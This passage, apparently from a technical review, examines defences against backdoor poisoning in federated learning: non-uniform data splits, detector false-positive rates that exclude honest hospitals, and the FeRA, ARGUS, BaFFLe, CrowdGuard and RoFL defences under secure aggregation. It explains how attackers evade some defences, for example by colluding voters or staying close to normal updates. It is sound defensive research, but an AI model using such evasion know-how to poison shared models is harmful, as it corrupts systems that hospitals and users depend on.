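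$$f(q) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{N} q_i^{\,\alpha p_i - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of classes and $p_i$ is the overall share of class $i$. As $\alpha$ grows, every participant's mix approaches the overall mix. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each participant ends up with examples of a single class.

Researchers often simplify this by using the exponent $\alpha - 1$ for every class, as *Modality Alignment Meets Federated Broadcasting* (2024) explains. The same $\alpha$ then gives a different distribution. With ten equally common classes, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 in the version with $p_i$ is equivalent to 0.05 in the simplified version, so it gives a far more uneven distribution than 0.5 does in the simplified version.

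In the simplified version, a class's share has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)}{N\alpha+1}}$$

With ten classes, each share averages 10%, and the typical deviation from that average is as follows.

| $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, percentage points | 21 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Some papers describe the parameter wrongly. Zheng and colleagues write that a larger value makes the data more uneven, although they interpret their own results correctly. A value of 1 makes every possible mix of classes equally likely, so a participant's largest class averages 29% of its data, compared with 10% under a uniform split. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) nevertheless describes a value of 1 as uniform across all classes. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated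 Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) treats 1 as highly uneven and uses a million for nearly even data.

The actual class counts are therefore more informative than the parameter. *Fast Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Hybrid Client Selection* (2022) reports some of these counts for CIFAR-10 with an $\alpha$ of 0.001. One participant has 467 of its 500 pictures in a single class, but another has 239, 117, 100 and 33 in its four largest classes. At that $\alpha$, the simplified formula would put nearly all of a participant's pictures in one class, so the paper may scale the parameter differently.

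Uneven data can help attackers in two ways. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) found that it leaves fewer honest participants with enough correctly labelled examples of each class to counteract an attack. It also weakens many defences. In tests against an attack called 3DFed, *MARS* (2025) reports that FLAME's overall defence score fell from 86% with an $\alpha$ of 10 to about 30% on more uneven data. *FedBAP* (2025) reports a similar decline for most of the defences it tested. However, a detector called FLDetector did worse on even data in the *MARS* tests.

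### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10 of 1,000 participants are malicious, and a detector has a true positive rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 6%. Sandeepa and colleagues reported these rates for SHERPA on pictures of clothing. On average, the detector flags about nine attackers and 59 honest participants, so the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.92 \times 10}{0.92 \times 10 + 0.06 \times 990} = \frac{9.2}{68.6} \approx 13\%$$

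Half of the participants in Sandeepa and colleagues' experiment were malicious, so 94% of flags were correct at the same rates. If only ten of 1,000 participants were attackers, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% for 50% of flags to be correct, and to 0.1% for 90% to be correct.

Checking participants a second time helps if the detector's errors are random. If the server excludes only participants that the detector flags in two separate rounds, it removes 8.5 attackers and 3.6 honest participants on average, so 70% of exclusions are correct. But a specialist hospital has the same kind of patients in every round. If the detector flags the same 59 honest participants each time, a second check clears none of them.

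An average false positive rate also doesn't show which honest participants are wrongly flagged. Suppose 50 of the 990 honest participants have rare data. A detector that flags all 50 and 1% of the other 940 has a false positive rate of 6%. Reporting only that average would conceal that the detector excludes every participant with rare data.

### What exclusion costs

A shared model can lose the ability to diagnose a disease with little change in its overall accuracy. If 1% of test patients have a disease that only the specialist hospital treats, and the model misdiagnoses all of them because that hospital's data was excluded, those errors lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. The hospital may then receive a model that works badly for its own patients, although it contributed honestly. Excluding unusual participants can improve robustness at the expense of fairness. *RAB²-DEF*,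 which tries to protect honest participants with poor data, cites a list of requirements for trustworthy AI that includes both.

A detector that flags many participants can noticeably reduce accuracy. Biswas and colleagues tested a detector that looks for triggers in other participants' models, with two attackers among 16 participants. Rejecting every flagged model stopped the backdoor but also discarded 43.5% of all updates when data was distributed evenly across participants, and 82% when it was distributed very unevenly. In the uneven case, clean accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with an ideal defence that knew who the attackers were.

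*FedDLAD* (2025) calls this problem "benign exclusion". Its server averages the updates it trusts, compares each distrusted update with their average, and readmits the participant if the two directions are similar. This can bring back an ordinary participant that the detector flagged by mistake, but not the specialist hospital in the example, whose update points almost directly away from the others.

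### Attributions that shift without an attack

Feature attributions can change because the world has changed. Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, in *Explainable Federated Learning*, use them to study concept drift, a change over time in how the features relate to the correct answer. Their method uses SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's error on a whole data set instead of to one prediction. Each participant computes the scores for the shared model on its own data. The score $\phi_j$ is feature $j$'s contribution to reducing the error, and the scores satisfy

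$$\sum_j \phi_j = L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's error and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is its error when it has no information about any feature.

In one experiment with artificial data, Jagtani and colleagues made a feature more important for some participants after round 20. The feature's average score across all participants stayed flat, but its individual score rose for a participant whose data had changed and fell sharply for one whose data had not. The second participant's score probably fell because the shared model had adapted to the others' data. A monitor looking for sudden changes in individual scores could have flagged both participants, although neither was malicious.

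Attributions can also differ between participants that use the same model, because attributions depend on the background examples. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to a patient's risk score for each year of age. For a 60-year-old, the SHAP score for age is 0.1 × (60 − 40) = 2 if the background patients have an average age of 40. If the background patients come from a geriatric hospital and have an average age of 80, the SHAP score is −2.

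Jagtani and colleagues prove a limit on this effect for SAGE. Let $\Phi_j$ be the weighted average of the participants' scores for feature $j$, and $\phi_j^{\text{cent}}$ the score with all their data pooled as the background. Then

$$\bigl|\Phi_j - \phi_j^{\text{cent}}\bigr| \le L_j \sum_i w_i\, d(D_i, D_{\text{cent}})$$

where $w_i$ is participant $i$'s weight, $d$ measures how far its data $D_i$ are from the pooled data $D_{\text{cent}}$, and $L_j$ expresses how sensitive the score is to the background. More uneven data therefore allow a larger gap. A server that explains every model with the same probes and background examples avoids this source of disagreement, but it still has to deal with honest models that have learned different things.

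Jagtani and colleagues' drift detector compares the spread of participants' errors in each round with the spread in recent rounds. It averaged an F1 score of 0.97 on six data sets, where 1 means no missed changes and no false alarms, compared with 0.78 for the best of four standard methods. The researchers then used attributions to identify which feature had changed. The best attribution method averaged 0.85, on a scale where always ranking the right feature first scores 1 and always ranking it second scores 0.5.

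Attributions can therefore help an operator find out what changed, but not whether someone changed it on purpose. In several experiments, Jagtani and colleagues created drift by adding noise to a feature, such as glucose readings in a diabetes data set. A saboteur could do the same, and a hospital with a faulty glucose meter would produce similar data by accident.

### Looking for too little variation

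Honest participants with unusual data tend to stand out, so a defence can instead look for models that vary less than expected. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) does this with FeRA (Federated Representative-Attention), which examines the activity in a network's last layer before classification. Despite its name, FeRA does not use heat maps or feature attributions.

The server runs each participant's model and the shared model on 64 clean images and subtracts one set of activity from the other. The difference, $\Delta_i$, shows how participant $i$'s training changed the network's response to each image. Obioma and colleagues observed that these changes vary less when a participant trains on a backdoor than when it trains honestly. They suggest this is because an attacker has to map every image with the trigger to the same narrow set of responses.

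FeRA measures both the variation of $\Delta_i$ along its main direction, $\sigma_i$, and its overall size, $\delta_i$. It expresses each as a distance from the median, using the spread of the middle half of participants as the unit, and combines them:

$$s_i = 0.6\,\tilde{\sigma}_i + 0.4\,\tilde{\delta}_i$$

The main filter flags a participant if its $s_i$ is in the lower half, its weights are among the half least similar to the shared model's, and its similarity to its closest match among the other participants is in the top 40%. Another filter flags participants with an exceptionally large $\sigma_i$, which can indicate a scaled update. The server shrinks flagged participants' updates to a tenth of their size rather than excluding them.

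Obioma and colleagues tested FeRA on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them malicious. Ten of the 100 took part in each round. The table shows the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy, both in per cent, for the Neurotoxin attack.

| Defence | $\alpha$ = 0.2 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | $\alpha$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 / 88.3 | 91.5 / 87.9 | 89.8 / 87.5 |
| FLAME | 14.7 / 84.9 | 11.8 / 85.4 | 9.3 / 85.7 |
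| FLTrust | 10.4 / 85.9 | 8.7 / 86.5 | 7.2 / 86.9 |
| FeRA | 1.7 / 84.1 | 1.4 / 87.2 | 1.9 / 86.9 |

FeRA stopped the backdoor more reliably than the other defences at every level of data unevenness. But with the most uneven data, its clean accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower than the 88.3% reached without a defence. Obioma and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the difficulty of learning from uneven data. That is unconvincing because the undefended model learned from equally uneven data.

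FeRA became less effective when $\alpha$ fell to 0.1, which makes the mix of classes vary more between participants. The average success rate across eight attacks rose to 7.6%, and three attacks succeeded between 12.8% and 18.7% of the time. Obioma and colleagues call the data even when $\alpha$ is 1, but participants still have different mixes of classes at that setting, so those results do not show how FeRA performs when the mixes are the same.

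FeRA also flags many honest participants. With its default thresholds, its false positive rates were 16%, 26% and 36% in three runs. If ten of 1,000 participants were malicious, only about 6% of those flagged would be malicious, even at the lowest of these rates and the reported true positive rate of 94%. Shrinking flagged updates instead of discarding them is therefore sensible, but an honest hospital that is flagged still loses most of its influence. In a round with ten equally weighted participants, its share would fall from 10% to 1%.

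An honest hospital whose patients are all alike might also produce too little variation. FeRA reports no separate false positive rate for participants with such data, so it is unclear whether the defence penalises them.

### Asking the neighbours

Another way to separate attackers from unusual honest participants is to have several participants examine the same model. Biswas and colleagues developed ARGUS, which does this for decentralised learning. Decentralised learning works like federated learning but has no server. Each participant sends its model to a few neighbours and averages the models it receives with its own.

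A participant that receives a model tries to reconstruct a trigger using a few of its own pictures. If it finds a pattern that works more than half the time, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they have found a similar one. It rejects the model only if enough of them have.

This works because a real trigger is a property of the model, so different neighbours should reconstruct similar patterns. False alarms depend more on each neighbour's own data, so the patterns they produce tend to look random and differ between neighbours. If two neighbours both suspect the specialist hospital but find patterns in opposite corners of the picture, they accept its model.

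Biswas and colleagues set a threshold for how similar two patterns must be by generating 10,000 pairs of smooth random patterns and measuring the similarity within each pair. They chose the value that 99% of pairs stayed below, which was 0.42 for CIFAR-10. This method requires neither the trigger nor any training data.

In the main tests, two of the 16 participants were malicious, and each participant had three neighbours. The attackers knew about the defence and gave false answers to protect each other. The table shows the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

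| Defence | $\alpha$ = 0.25 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 / 35.3 | 72.4 / 43.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.8 / 41.5 | 15.1 / 47.4 |
| ARGUS | 6.9 / 45.6 | 1.7 / 53.3 |
| Ideal defence | 0.1 / 48.4 | 0.1 / 54.7 |

At an $\alpha$ of 0.25, asking the neighbours reduced the share of rejected updates from 82% to 14%, close to the 12.5% of participants who were malicious. On evenly distributed data, ARGUS had no advantage over Multi-Krum. Both reached a clean accuracy of 65.0%, and the backdoor succeeded 1.6% of the time with ARGUS and 0.1% with Multi-Krum.

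Biswas and colleagues report that ARGUS rejected 1.1% of honest updates and 80% of malicious ones on CIFAR-10. With ten attackers among 1,000 participants, 42% of rejections would be correct at these rates, compared with 13% in the earlier example. Rejections of honest updates were only weakly correlated from one round to the next (0.09), so repeated checks should help. ARGUS permanently expels a neighbour after repeated rejections, and Biswas and colleagues estimate that the chance of expelling a given honest neighbour within 50 rounds is at most 0.02%.

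Error rates were not as low on handwriting that differs naturally between writers, where ARGUS rejected between 27% and 40% of honest updates, depending on the trigger. Clean accuracy remained close to that of the ideal defence, perhaps because the participants' data still had enough in common. Rejecting a hospital's updates might reduce accuracy more if no other participant treats similar patients.

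ARGUS also checks only for small patterns added to a picture, so it does not cover natural triggers such as sunglasses. It can expel an honest participant whose model has picked up a backdoor from another participant. Biswas and colleagues consider this expulsion necessary to stop the backdoor from spreading.

### When most participants are not honest

Comparing participants with one another usually requires an honest majority. FeRA measures variation relative to the median, which attackers cannot control as long as they make up less than half of the participants in a round. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten participants at random, attackers will outnumber honest participants in about one round in 21. Obioma and colleagues capped the malicious share of each round at 40%, so they did not test rounds with a malicious majority.

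Attackers can also be a small share of all participants but a majority of those with evidence on a particular question. Suppose only three of 100 hospitals treat a rare disease, and two of those three are the only attackers. If the two agree on a false diagnosis, the honest hospital's model will look like the exception.

Even when most participants are honest, ARGUS needs enough honest neighbours to confirm a suspicion. Biswas and colleagues tested a ring of 16 participants with two attackers next to each other. The honest participants on either side of the attackers had nobody honest to confirm their suspicions, and the backdoor succeeded 48.5% of the time in their models, compared with an average of 5.7% in the others' models.

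Requiring more confirmations makes it harder for attackers to frame an honest participant but easier for them to protect each other. In a network of eight participants, four of them malicious, Biswas and colleagues required three confirmations. ARGUS then rejected no honest updates, but it caught only 16.4% of malicious ones, and the backdoor succeeded 26% of the time.

FLTrust does not rely on a majority, but the server's clean data must represent unusual participants too. In the hospital example, if that data came from general hospitals, the server's update would resemble theirs, and FLTrust would give the honest specialist a trust score of zero.

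## Can the server inspect individual updates at all?

Krum, FLAME, SHERPA and GradCAM-AE all need the server to read each participant's update. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this, so an operator who uses it cannot run any of these defences as published. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine secure aggregation with such defences, and they differ in how much they leave for an explanation method to examine.

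### How masks hide an update

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known protocol. Every pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. All sums wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked value can be any number below that limit, whatever the update was.

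Suppose the limit is 100 and participants 1, 2 and 3 have updates of 5, 3 and 9. Participants 1 and 2 agree on the mask 40, participants 1 and 3 on 73, and participants 2 and 3 on 25.

| Participant | Update | Masks | Value sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +40, +73 | 118, which wraps to 18 |
| 2 | 3 | −40, +25 | −12, which wraps to 88 |
| 3 | 9 | −73, −25 | −89, which wraps to 11 |
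| Sum | 17 | 0 | 117, which wraps to 17 |

The server gets the correct sum, 17, but cannot work back to the updates. Updates of 10, 2 and 5 with masks of 40, 68 and 26 would have produced the same three messages. In general, with $x_u$ as the update of participant $u$ and $s_{u,v}$ as the mask it shares with $v$, the server receives

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

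where $R$ is the limit. Bonawitz and colleagues show that these values look completely random apart from their sum.

A real update has millions of entries, and each entry needs its own mask. Each pair of participants therefore agrees only on a short random seed, which both expand into the same long list of masks.

Phones that lose their connection are a bigger problem. If participant 3 disappears before sending its value, the other two values add up to 6 instead of 8, because its masks no longer cancel. Each participant therefore splits its secret key into pieces and gives the pieces to the others in advance. If enough participants are still online, the server can use their pieces to rebuild the missing masks (73 + 25 = 98) and subtract them, which gives 8.

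This repair creates a new risk because participant 3's value might arrive after the server has learned that participant's shared masks. Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask. The others will help the server remove either a participant's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

The protection is practical. For about 1,000 participants and a million weights, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that it uses 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates openly. But the number of pairs grows quickly, and 1,000 participants already form 499,500. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies the reconstruction of masks after participants drop out as a major bottleneck. The SecAgg+ protocol has each participant share masks with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces the server's overhead from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ participants.

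### What is left to explain

If the server rebuilds a participant's model from a masked update, it gets a network with random weights, so any explanation of that model is meaningless. The server can still explain the new shared model, but that does not show which participant planted a backdoor.

Suppose the model is linear, so that averaging the weights also averages the SHAP scores. If a sticker scores 0 in nine participants' models and 0.5 in the tenth, it scores 0.05 in the shared model. The result would be the same if it scored 0.05 in all ten. A server that sees only the shared model can't distinguish these cases. It has no individual updates to cluster or check for outliers, and an investigator has no stored updates to trace an error through.

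*SAFELearning* (2021) notes that when updates are hidden, a malicious participant can submit any values it likes, and that a server without validation data will find this difficult to detect.

Operators accept not seeing individual updates because a single update can leak private data, such as the words someone typed. Secure aggregation reveals only that somebody in the group typed them. Sandeepa and colleagues present SHERPA as a defence for privacy-preserving federated learning, but their server receives every participant's model in readable form. They built SHERPA with Flower, a software framework that offers optional secure aggregation, so an operator using Flower could have either secure aggregation or SHERPA, but not both.

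### Letting participants vote on the shared model

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) leaves the updates hidden and checks only their combined result. In each round, ten participants test the new shared model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. If enough vote against it, the server returns to the previous model.

A voter measures how the model's error rates changed for each class. For example, it measures how often the model misses pictures of birds and how often it mistakes other pictures for birds. If these rates usually move by less than one percentage point per round, and the rate of mistaking other pictures for birds rises by six, the voter objects. Under the published rule, the voter compares each change with those from about 20 recently accepted models and looks for outliers.

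The main test used a scaled, single-round attack on CIFAR-10 that made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. No voter had pictures of such cars. With a history of 20 models and a threshold of five objections, the voters caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean rounds. A server checking the model with its own data also caught every attack but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds. The second task, on handwritten characters, used label flipping, which any voter with the affected characters could notice.

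BaFFLe assumes that a backdoor changes the model's mistakes on ordinary inputs, but a careful attacker tries to prevent this. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) later tested BaFFLe against an attacker that trained its update to stay close to normal, and the backdoor reached a success rate of 80%.

Voting also requires more than a simple majority of honest voters, because uneven data can lead honest voters to the wrong conclusion. Andreina and colleagues calculate that if half of the honest voters misjudge a poisoned model, the method can tolerate only three malicious voters out of ten.

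Even when the server detects an attack, it has to discard the honest updates along with the malicious one. If ten of 100 participants are attackers and the server selects ten at random each round, catching every attack would mean discarding about two thirds of the rounds. The attackers would remain among the participants, because the server can't identify them.

Voters in this design could also use feature attribution to explain the shared model's answers on their own data, and object if the explanations changed abruptly. Andreina and colleagues did not try this. It could improve on counting mistakes if a backdoor changes the explanations but not the answers. However, a single attacker may have little effect on the shared model, and the voters' pictures will rarely contain the trigger.

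### Inspecting models inside protected hardware

CrowdGuard still inspects individual updates, but does so inside secure enclaves, areas of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read. Participants send their models in encrypted form to an enclave on the server, which forwards them to enclaves on the other participants' machines. Before sending anything, each side checks that the other's enclave is running the agreed program. The enclaves test the models on local data and release only votes.

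The program examines the outputs of every layer of the network. For each picture, it measures how far a model's outputs moved from those of the shared model, and divides this by the same distance for the local participant's own model. It then subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign. If the local model moved by 0.20 and two others moved by 0.30 and 0.60, the others' ratios are 1.5 and 3, and their scores are 0.25 and 4. In this example, the second of the two moved twice as far as the first, but its score is 16 times as high.

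The program then runs statistical tests on the scores to find signs of poisoning. If it finds any, it sorts the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and repeats the tests. A malicious participant cannot change the program in its enclave but can give it false data, so the server combines the votes in two steps to limit the influence of false ones.

Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard caught every malicious model and flagged no benign ones in almost all their tests. The tests included pixel-pattern and semantic triggers, very uneven data, and up to 49 attackers among 100 participants. The exception was the first round of training from random weights, when CrowdGuard accepted every model, but the backdoor did not take hold in that round.

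In the standard test, nine of 20 participants were malicious. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 80% of the time, and the attack lowered clean accuracy only from 62.0% to 61.5%. The malicious models therefore did not stand out by making the shared model much less accurate. This makes the test better evidence than the FL-CLEANER tests that a backdoor can show in a network's layers when the trigger is absent. The result also agrees with Denain and Steinhardt's finding that layer activity revealed more than attribution maps did.

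Rieger and colleagues go further and argue that an attacker cannot avoid changing some neurons' behaviour. They base this on trained networks, and it does not hold for every possible network. In the three-input model with a silent backdoor, the extra neuron outputs zero on clean inputs, so this inspection would also find nothing. The experiments used only small image networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the method scored perfectly on both, so harder tests would be useful.

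Participants also have to trust the hardware. Researchers have extracted data from enclaves by observing side effects such as memory access. Rieger and colleagues do not study such attacks. Hospitals with their own servers may have suitable processors, but many phones do not let outside developers use theirs this way. If only some participants can vote, attackers may be a majority of the voters even when most participants are honest.

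Of the alternatives, an enclave leaves the most room for feature attribution. A program inside it could compute SHAP scores or Grad-CAM maps for each model and compare them as SHERPA and GradCAM-AE do. But to show a hospital why it was excluded, the operator would have to release an explanation from the enclave, and that explanation could reveal something about the private images used as probes.

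### Proving that a hidden update is small

The server can also enforce norm clipping without seeing the updates. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, have each participant send a commitment to every entry of its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since it hides the value but prevents the sender from changing it later. For a value $w$ and a random number $r$, it has the form

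$$\mathrm{Com}(w, r) = g^w h^r$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which exponents are hard to recover. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them, so the server can combine all the envelopes and open only the total.

Each participant also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the update's length is below the bound and reveals nothing else about it. The proof has to show that each entry is small, as well as the sum of the squares, because the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit. If that limit were 100, an entry of 50 would have a square of 2,500, which wraps to 0 and adds nothing to the measured length.

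These proofs stop attacks that rely on enlarged updates. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, a bound on update size prevented all the one-round attacks they tried. It did not stop an attacker who controlled one participant in every round and targeted rare inputs. That backdoor succeeded more than 50% of the time after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary pictures with an added pixel pattern behaved like rare inputs, so backdoors with artificial triggers have the same advantage. Lycklama and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could take part so persistently in a system with very many participants.

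Creating the proofs takes a lot of computation. For a model with 262,000 weights, it took over two and a half minutes on a powerful machine and about eight on a weaker one. Each participant uploaded 51 or 75 megabytes (48 or 72 times the size of the bare update), depending on how the bound measures length. If the server checks only a random selection of entries, the time on the powerful machine falls from 154 seconds to nine, but the upload stays about the same size. The upload grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with a billion weights would require about 200 gigabytes per participant per round.

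Feature attribution is almost unusable here. In principle, a RoFL participant can prove any statement that a program can check, including that a model's SHAP scores are close to a reference. But for SHAP scores, the participant would have to prove that it had run the whole network correctly many times, and the shortcuts that make the length proofs feasible might not apply.

Such checks are more efficient with two servers that do not share information. A participant could split an update of 5 into 62 and 43, which add to 105 and wrap around to 5, and send one part to each server. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on conversations with companies, that organisations have struggled to put this into practice, even with a non-profit running the second server.

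### Summing in small groups

A simpler compromise is to run secure aggregation separately within small groups. The server then receives one sum per group and can compute an explanation for each group's average model. This needs no special hardware, but it weakens privacy and detection.

Suppose ten of 100 participants are malicious, the server forms groups at random, and a perfect detector removes every group that contains an attacker.

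| Group size | Attacker's share of its group's model | Groups with an attacker | Honest participants removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% | 35% |
| 10 | 10% | 67% | 63% |

Larger groups hide each participant better, but they dilute the backdoor, and each correct detection removes more honest participants. With groups of two, the detector removes few honest participants, but anyone who cooperates with the server can subtract their own update and expose their partner's. Feature attribution is still possible, but its results describe groups rather than individuals, so a hospital with unusual patients would make its whole group look suspicious.

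### What the explanations cost

Even a server that can read every model needs enough computing power to produce the explanations. An exact Shapley value for one pixel of a 28 by 28 picture requires a comparison for each of the roughly $5 \times 10^{235}$ subsets of the other 783 pixels. Sandeepa and colleagues print this exact formula in their algorithm and cite it as the reason for SHERPA's computing time, but their experiments used gradient-based approximations, which is why the times are so short.

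On MNIST, the time grew roughly in line with the number of probe inputs:

| Probe inputs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 0.525 | 1.208 | 2.568 | 5.130 |

Sandeepa and colleagues do not say whether these times cover one participant or all of them. They more likely cover one, because in a separate measurement a round took 8.9 seconds with ten participants and 16.0 seconds with 20, or 0.8 to 0.9 seconds per participant. At 0.8 seconds each, a round with 1,000 participants would take about 13 minutes on the same machine. With ten probes, which take 5.13 seconds per participant, it would take nearly an hour and a half.

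They argue that this matters little because a server has plenty of computing power and can examine each model as it arrives. The work is also easy to divide among machines. For a consortium of 20 hospitals with a small network, the computation is hardly an obstacle.

The amount of computation also depends on the type of data. With 20 participants, a round took 1.3 seconds on network traffic records, which have far fewer features than pictures. Larger pictures and more classes require more computation. SHERPA compares 7,840 scores per participant for each MNIST probe, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 1,000 possible classes would produce about 50 million.

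Larger networks make every step slower, because each approximate SHAP score requires running the network repeatedly. If a sampling method used 1,000 altered copies of each probe, 20 participants and ten probes would require 200,000 runs per round. Grad-CAM with one picture, as in GradCAM-AE, requires one forward and one backward pass per participant, or 20 of each per round.

Protected hardware also adds computing time. In the CrowdGuard experiments, testing 20 models took 29.5 seconds in an enclave and 12.8 seconds with an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference came from running the networks, which SHAP would have to do many times.
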